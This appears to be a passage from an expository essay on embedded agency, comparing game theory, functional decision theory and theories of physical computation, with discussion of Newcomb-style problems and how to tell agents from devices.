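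*Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 work on the mathematics of AI agents, explains how the definition works. At each time step, the environment may produce a new agent program and new hardware to run it on. The agent's observation is thus part of the new agent, and so is its action. Let π₁, π₂, …, π_t be the agents so far. The value of this history is

V(π₁…π_t) = Σ ρ(π_{t+1} | π₁…π_t) · [γ_{t+1} · u(π₁…π_{t+1}) + V(π₁…π_{t+1})],

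where the sum runs over all possible next agents. Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces a given next agent, u is the utility of the resulting history, and γ is a discount on later steps. The best agent is the starting program π₁ with the highest value, subject to a limit on its length. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that without this limit, when nothing is known about the environment, the best program might be infinitely long.

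This definition can include every constraint described above. If B reads A's memory, overwrites it or lets A run out of time, ρ already includes the effect on A. But whoever calculates V has to know all of these effects in advance, so the definition gives A no method for predicting B. Demski and Garrabrant object that the framework depends on a kind of super-intelligent designer who considers the world from outside and chooses an agent to put into it. An embedded agent has no such outside position from which to decide how to think. Wyeth and Hutter make a related criticism. They say the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence.

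If an agent is viewed as part of its environment, its future versions are also agents it has to predict, even though they share its goals. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarises work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on a self-modifying agent that treats its successors as ordinary parts of the world. In one model based on formal logic, a naive way of reasoning about successors lets the agent put off an important task forever, because each version can leave the task to the next, trusting that some later version will do it.

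Lewandowski and colleagues assume more about the physics. Their environment is made of cells that all follow the same local rule, and this rule can simulate any program. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite set of these cells, divided into input cells, output cells and an internal state, and the world's rule carries out the agent's computation.

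The usual picture of an agent with fixed inputs and outputs then holds only if, for some number of steps k, the outside cells that can influence the agent's internal state over those steps are exactly its input cells. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent is equivalent to a policy acting on a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the single-agent model that interactive POMDPs extend. The proof no longer applies if a neighbouring cell can influence the internal state by some other route. A dualistic description is therefore sometimes accurate for an embedded agent, but only because of how the cells around it are arranged.

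Lewandowski and colleagues describe one agent on a grid, but the same grid has room for two, A and B. Suppose B occupies a block of 100 by 100 cells and A wants to predict B's exact state 50 steps ahead. Under the grid's local rule, influence can travel one cell per step, so A may need to know the state of B's cells and of every other cell within 50 cells of B. That is a block of 200 by 200, or 40,000 cells, four times as many as B occupies. If A is within 50 cells of B, some of those cells are A's own. A may then have to predict part of itself in order to predict B, even if B has no model of A.

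Their main interest is the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is always bigger than the agent, so the best use of a limited memory is to keep adapting. They measure an agent's adaptability by its *interactivity*,

I = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour),

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but its past makes that behaviour predictable. No agent can compute K exactly, so in practice they compare the errors of two predictors, one that stops learning now and one that continues. They prove that an agent seeking to maximise this second measure is limited by its capacity and does worse than it could if it stops learning.

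In another test of the measure, neural networks observed only their own actions. Deep linear networks kept producing behaviour that their predictors could keep learning, and adding layers increased their interactivity considerably. Networks with a standard nonlinear component collapsed into actions with no predictable structure. An agent can therefore become unpredictable to itself even when it controls everything it observes.

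The theorem about continued learning is less general than it sounds, because interactivity directly rewards learning. If the predictor stops changing, the two errors are the same and the agent scores zero by definition. An agent with another goal may lose nothing by stopping. For example, if A wins by matching B and B always plays heads, A can learn this once and then stop learning.

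## Whether the other agent is an algorithm or a physical system

In the Game of Life, one rule updates every cell, and it doesn't specify which cells belong to an agent or which program that agent runs. Game theory instead starts with a list of players. An agent that has to find its opponents in the physical world needs a way to identify the players from a low-level description, like the states of the cells.

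### The charge against game theory

Demski and Garrabrant object that game theorists split the world into agents and everything else, then handle the agents in a special way. They call this "almost as bad as dualistic models of agency". They make the complaint only briefly. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. A game-theoretic model describes most of the world by rules, which give the payoffs for each combination of moves. It describes opponents by types or strategies, and predicts them by assuming that they play best responses.
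2. An embedded agent's opponents consist of the same kinds of parts as everything else in its world.
3. Nobody tells an embedded agent which of those parts are opponents, so a theory of how it should model its world has to explain how it can find out.
4. Game theory takes the answer as given, so it is at best part of such a theory.

They raise a similar worry about decision problems. Anyone who asks which agent would do best in a given problem has already divided the universe into an agent and the rest, with a hole where the agent goes, and they think making that division is most of the work.

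A game theorist can resist the third premise. The theory of chess doesn't explain how to recognise a chessboard, and this isn't considered a flaw. Demski and Garrabrant themselves hold that an agent smaller than its world needs high-level models, such as models of tables and chairs instead of atoms. "Player" seems as useful a high-level concept as "chair", because predicting B's behaviour from her wish to mismatch the pennies takes far less computation than predicting it from the positions of her atoms. On this defence, the split is an idealisation, and a good one as long as it leads to correct predictions of her moves.

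The defence works for an economist who already knows who the players are, but less well for an embedded agent, which has to identify them itself. It is also unclear when the idealisation fails. Demski and Garrabrant point out that models at different levels don't line up exactly, and a contradiction between them may be a harmless approximation or a sign that one of them needs revising.

Reflective oracles remove some of the special treatment of other agents, since they let A's model of the world include B in the same way it includes a rock. But the model still describes B as a program, and it isn't obvious what makes it true that a physical system is running one program rather than another.

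### Does a rock run every program?

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a rule for moving between them. Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07, and an automaton that switches back and forth between two states, "tails" and "heads". The rock's total physical state never repeats, because the radiation reaching it from outside is always slightly different. Let s₁ be the set of physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. If "tails" means being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "heads" means being in s₂, s₄ or s₆, the rock alternates between tails and heads, as B did in Foster and Young's example.

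The same recipe works for any automaton without inputs. If such a mapping were enough for implementation, A would learn nothing from being certain which of these automata B implements, because the table between A and B would implement it too.

Chalmers replies that the mapping covers only what happened, whereas a real implementation must satisfy conditionals such as "if the system were in state p, it would move to state q", however it came to be in p. If conditions around the rock had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state with no label. The automaton may also have states it never visits on this run, and Putnam's mapping matches nothing in the rock to them. The rock therefore reproduces only a *trace*, the series of states from a single run. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends the weaker result that every open system implements an automaton's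 trace over a finite time.

A trace is not enough to model an opponent, because A consults his model of B to learn what she would do after moves he hasn't yet made. He needs her strategy, which gives her move after every history. Nobody can even write down the rock's labels until the seven minutes are over.

Conditionals alone do not remove the problem, however. Chalmers shows that any system with a clock and a dial satisfies them for every automaton without inputs. The clock runs through a series of states, which provides reliable transitions. The dial stays wherever someone sets it, and its spare settings supply labels for the unvisited states. He concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind.

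Adding inputs rules out the rock, because a system must now be one that would have responded correctly to inputs it never received. But this requirement still permits odd implementations. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs 0 for every input with one that tests whether its input is prime, then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine also has a dial and records its inputs, it implements the second. By that standard, a B who plays heads without thinking and takes notes also implements an automaton that simulates A every round and then plays heads regardless.

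Chalmers's solution is to give the states internal structure. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, each state has several components, and each component's next value depends on the current values of the components and on the input. An implementation needs a separate physical region for each component, and these regions must affect one another as the rule requires, even for combinations of values that never occur. Putnam's construction would meet this requirement only if every region recorded everything about all the others. With three components, the system would triple in size at each step. It would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps, and would soon be larger than the known universe.

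Chalmers leaves two problems open. His definition still counts these enormous cheats as implementations, although he thinks it shouldn't. It may also be too strict, because it requires each component to have a fixed region, and a computer with virtual memory moves its data around.

Chalmers's account makes it unlikely that a rock runs a complicated program, but it doesn't limit each system to one program. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow a system to implement different complex automata at once, and Chalmers accepts that this can happen. Müller (2014), in *Pancomputationalism*, adds that different physical processes can carry out the same computation and that one process can carry out different computations. "Which program is B running?" may therefore have several correct answers, though far fewer than Putnam claimed. An inspector who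 checks B's machine, as in the games between programs, can still discover that she isn't running the code she displayed.

### Choosing for every place that computes the choice

Whether the other agent is an algorithm or a physical system matters more in functional decision theory than in game theory. In Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), *Functional Decision Theory*, a rational agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. The same function may also be computed elsewhere, such as in a twin's brain or a predictor's model of the agent, and the agent counts the effects there too.

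The formulas show how this differs from the rival theories. Let V be the payoff, x what the agent has observed, and F its decision function. The theories choose the action a that maximises

- evidential: E[V | x, act = a]
- causal: E[V | x, do(act = a)]
- functional: E[V | do(F(x) = a)]

Here E is the expected value, and "do" means setting a quantity, updating whatever depends on it, and leaving everything else unchanged. A functional agent revises its beliefs about everything that depends on the function's output, while a causal agent revises only its beliefs about what the action causes.

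Yudkowsky and Soares call this last relation *subjunctive dependence*. Working calculators in Paris and Tokyo will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, so someone who sees one answer can infer the other. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other in this way, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo. Levinstein and Soares (2020) give a similar definition in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where different implementations of a function have identical results even when the agent imagines an output that the function does not actually give.

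The smoking lesion, a standard example, separates functional from evidential reasoning. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion that makes people love smoking also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential agent refrains because smoking would be bad news. A functional agent smokes because the lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision. In their standard forms, the theories give these answers:

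| | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Cooperate | One box | Refrain |
| Causal | Defect | Both boxes | Smoke |
| Functional | Cooperate | One box | Smoke |

Many people would like a decision theory to give the functional answers. But to apply functional decision theory, an agent has to know which parts of the physical world depend on its decision function and which are only correlated with its action. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that someone supplies a graph of these dependencies. They describe working out the graph from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

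### Objections about what counts as the same computation

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill objects that a predictor can do better than chance without anything like a copy of the agent's algorithm. For example, Scots might tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English both, and the predictor might know only where the agent comes from. Functional decision theory then seems to treat the prediction as merely correlated with the agent's choice and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill reports that Demski suggested accepting this result. MacAskill replies that the theory then loses much of its appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

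Demski's suggestion seems right for an agent who knows that the predictor is using only the agent's nationality. The agent's decision doesn't affect its nationality, so it doesn't affect the prediction either. People who feel that the agent should take one box anyway have an evidential intuition, which functional decision theory was never meant to fully satisfy.

MacAskill's next objection is about borderline cases. He imagines a lesion that influences both the agent's choice and the contents of the box, and that gradually becomes more complicated until it is a full predictor. At some point the recommendation must switch from two boxes to one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference. But any theory that compares expected values switches at some threshold, as evidential agents do in the prisoner's dilemma when the chance of matching passes 5/7. The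 objection therefore has force only if the degree of dependence also changes suddenly. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it, which suggests a gradual change, but they have no way to measure its degree.

Finally, MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means "negative" there, but the same function if it means "positive". Nothing physical in the machines determines which reading is correct, so he thinks the advice of functional decision theory is indeterminate too.

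Chalmers's conditions don't settle the case, since he leaves open how to map a system's outputs. But the example may matter less than MacAskill thinks. On either reading, each calculator's display determines the other's, and a predictor who simulates the agent on the foreign machine and knows its notation will fill the box in the same cases. The agent therefore only needs to know whether the contents of the box would vary with its own output, not what the minus sign means.

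MacAskill expects the same difficulty for any account of dependence. If the American economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, imagining a different decision would mean imagining a different economy. Chalmers requires a system that implements an algorithm to have interacting parts that match the algorithm's, which makes accidental matches very unlikely for a complicated algorithm. They are more likely for a simple one, and a great many systems may implement a short rule such as "take the larger amount".

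### Supposing that mathematics were different

The function F gives the same output for the same input as a matter of logic. A functional agent that will take one box must therefore suppose a mathematical falsehood when it asks what would happen if F's output were to take two. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that no good model of such suppositions exists. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if F's output were to take two boxes, the opaque box would both be empty and contain a million dollars. The spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem arise in much the same way.

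Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. This is a fair reply for an agent that hasn't yet worked out its decision, because it doesn't yet know F's output, but it is less convincing for an agent that already knows what it will do. Schwarz asks why the agent should not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses two boxes. This is an ordinary possibility, since such agents could exist.

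Schwarz also disputes the claim that functional agents do better. In one of his cases, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would still rather exist than not. He believes that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, so it tells him to have them. A causal agent would have no children and be happier. The example depends on father and son having the same evidence, since the theory may recommend different choices given different evidence, but Schwarz can stipulate that they do.

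He adds that cooperation between twins doesn't require a new decision theory. Suppose each twin values the other's payoff as much as its own. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is then worth 6 against a cooperator and 5 against a defector, while defecting is worth 5 and 2, so a causal agent with these values cooperates. This doesn't show what two selfish copies should do.

### The bomb

MacAskill's best-known case has two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if the agent takes that box. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulated agent took the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted "right", so the bomb is in the left box. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because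 if F's output were "left", the simulation would have taken the left box and there would be no bomb.

MacAskill considers this decisive because an agent that is certain of each action's outcome should choose the action with the best outcome, and burning to death is worse than losing $100.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend similar choices by comparing how different kinds of agent fare. An agent that always takes the right box loses $100. One that always takes the left box has a 10⁻²⁴ probability of losing its life, which it values at D dollars. Its expected loss is smaller as long as D is below 10²⁶. Even a causal agent would willingly commit to taking the left box before the prediction. The dispute is over whether that calculation should still guide someone who has read the note.

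Schwarz discusses a similar case, in which paying a blackmailer $1 would avert ruin, and says that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. That seems true of the bomb as well. An engineer who builds agents that others will predict has good reason to care about the first calculation, but this does not show that the person in front of the bomb is reasoning badly by taking the other box.

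### Starting from the physics

An agent using functional decision theory starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the world, but an agent could also start with the world. AIXI's hypotheses describe an environment with a slot that the agent fits into. Demski and Garrabrant describe an alternative with three parts: what the agent knows about itself by introspection, a hypothesis about the physical universe, and a *bridging hypothesis* that connects the two.

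For example, a robot might have the experience "red light", a physical hypothesis about the currents in its circuits, and a bridging hypothesis that it sees red whenever a particular circuit carries a current. It can then predict that a hammer blow to that circuit will end the experience. AIXI cannot represent this possibility, because all its hypotheses are about what it will observe next.

Demski and Garrabrant are unsure that this is the right structure. They remark that it isn't how they imagine babies learning, and that it describes the universe from no particular point of view before locating the agent in it. Bridging hypotheses also face Putnam's problem. If any mapping is allowed, some mapping will match the states of a rock to the robot's experiences. Preferring simple mappings would help, because one that labels the rock's state minute by minute takes a long description. But the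 agent's beliefs about where it is would then depend on which mappings are short in its language.

In Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, published in 2021, the agent instead reasons about which computations the universe runs. It has joint beliefs about the physical world and the outputs of programs, and its hypotheses have no slot for the agent itself. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent uses sets of probability distributions where a Bayesian would use one, and judges its options by the worst case in the set. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical facts would have been different had the program's output been different. A rock looks the same whatever a complicated program outputs, so it does not run that program.

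This condition resembles Chalmers's demand for conditionals, but here the physical facts depend on the mathematical ones. The agent looks for itself among the computations that the universe runs, and it can look for opponents there too. An awkward consequence of the theory is that the agent can never count the running of an additional computation as a loss, so it cannot want to prevent a simulation of someone suffering. The theory also faces the difficulty Schwarz raised, because it needs an account of what it would mean for a program to have a different output.

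### Telling agents from devices

A list of the computations the universe runs would include thermostats and pocket calculators as well as opponents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts a system as an agent if treating it as one predicts it well. One can predict a chess computer from its circuits, from its design, or by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett calls the last approach the *intentional stance*. It is usually the only practical way to predict a good chess program, but it adds nothing to predictions about a rock.

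*Agents and Devices*, a 2018 paper by Orseau, McGill and Legg, uses Bayesian inference to compare two families of hypotheses about a system. One describes the system as a device that maps inputs to outputs, and the other describes it as an agent pursuing a goal. Suppose a system in a maze finds its usual route blocked and takes a detour. If the detour has a 1% probability under the device hypotheses and an 80% probability under the agent hypotheses, observing it multiplies the odds that the system is an agent by 80. The result is a probability rather than a yes or no, and it depends on the priors.

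*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2023) proposes a causal test, by which a system is roughly an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper uses this definition to derive an algorithm that can detect agents in data, under certain assumptions. In matching pennies, A could test B by having the payoffs reversed so that B now wins when the pennies match. If B finds out and starts trying to match, she is an agent by this definition. If she keeps playing the same moves, she may be a machine with a fixed list.

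The test gives sensible results in some harder cases. In Chicken, a driver who has thrown her steering wheel out of the window can no longer adapt, so the other driver should treat her car like a falling boulder. DupocBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, contains no payoffs and would behave the same way if they changed, so the adaptable agent is the player who submitted it. If A knows where the adaptation happens, he can tell whether he can still influence it.

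These criteria partly answer the charge against game theory. An agent that can apply them can infer from evidence which parts of the world are players, so nobody has to divide the world in advance. But testing B's response to new payoffs requires control over her situation, and an opponent who knows about the test may hide how well she can adapt.

### What the abstract description leaves out

Even after A identifies B's strategy or program, he may predict her badly, because an abstract description leaves out the physical process that carries it out.

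Two grim-trigger algorithms that never defect first will cooperate forever if they run without error. Suppose instead that they run on physical machines, each with a 1% chance per round of making the wrong move. The chance that neither machine has made an error falls below one half by round 35, and after one machine wrongly defects, the other's algorithm calls for defection in every later round.

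A strategy specifies a move for every history but not how long it takes to find that move. Two programs can implement the same strategy, one by looking up each move in a table and the other by a computation that takes 2ᵗ seconds in round t. If they have an hour for each move, the second program misses the deadline from round 12 onwards.

Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move, so an agent B that plays it can store that move in a single bit. If A can tamper with the bit, A can defect every round and reset it to "cooperated" each time. A then gets 5 points a round and B gets nothing. No sequence of moves in the ordinary game could exploit tit-for-tat like this.

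An ordinary action by one agent can directly change another agent's model of it. Suppose A and B are companies, and B's model of A is an analyst who used to work at A. If A hires her back to fill a vacancy, B loses its model of A. The interactive POMDP excludes such cases by assuming that actions never directly change another agent's model.

A game theorist can add each of these to the game, as a chance of error, a deadline or an extra move. The larger game may then be enough to predict B. But someone has to notice the possibility first, and they can't tell from a description of B's strategy that A can access her memory.

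### When the model is another instance

If a predictor's model of an agent carries out the agent's own reasoning, it may count as a second instance of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a functional agent facing Newcomb's predictor in effect has a "twin" inside the predictor's mind. If the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent and gives it the same observations, any argument that leads the original to conclude "I am the real one" will lead the simulation to conclude the same thing, wrongly. The agent therefore can't determine by introspection which of the two it is.

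This uncertainty can change what a causal agent should do. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent thinks there is a probability s that it is the simulation, and cares about how much money the original receives. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is the original, taking one box costs $1,000. Taking one box is better when

s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000, that is, when s > 1/1,001.

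A causal agent that thinks there is even a 1% chance that it is the simulation should therefore take one box. This argument fails if the agent cares only about its own money and a simulation never gets to spend any.

The same uncertainty weakens the bomb example. If the predictor simulated the agent and showed the simulation the note, then an agent disposed to take the left box is almost always the simulation when it reads the note. The original reads it only when the predictor has made an error, which happens once in a trillion trillion cases. MacAskill can stipulate that the agent is certain that it is the original and that it will burn if it takes the left box, but a faithful simulation would be equally certain. Appealing to simulation does not help if the predictor used a method that never carries out the agent's reasoning, such as a short proof about its code.

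One of the open problems Demski and Garrabrant list for embedded agents is reasoning about how many copies of oneself exist. The probability s depends on how we count instances, which depends on what makes a physical process an instance. It is not clear whether s should rise if the predictor runs the simulation a thousand times, or if it runs the simulation once on a machine with a thousand redundant circuits.

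If B simulates A exactly in matching pennies and plays the opposite, working out which instance he is would not help A. To win even half the rounds, he needs a coin toss that her simulation doesn't include.
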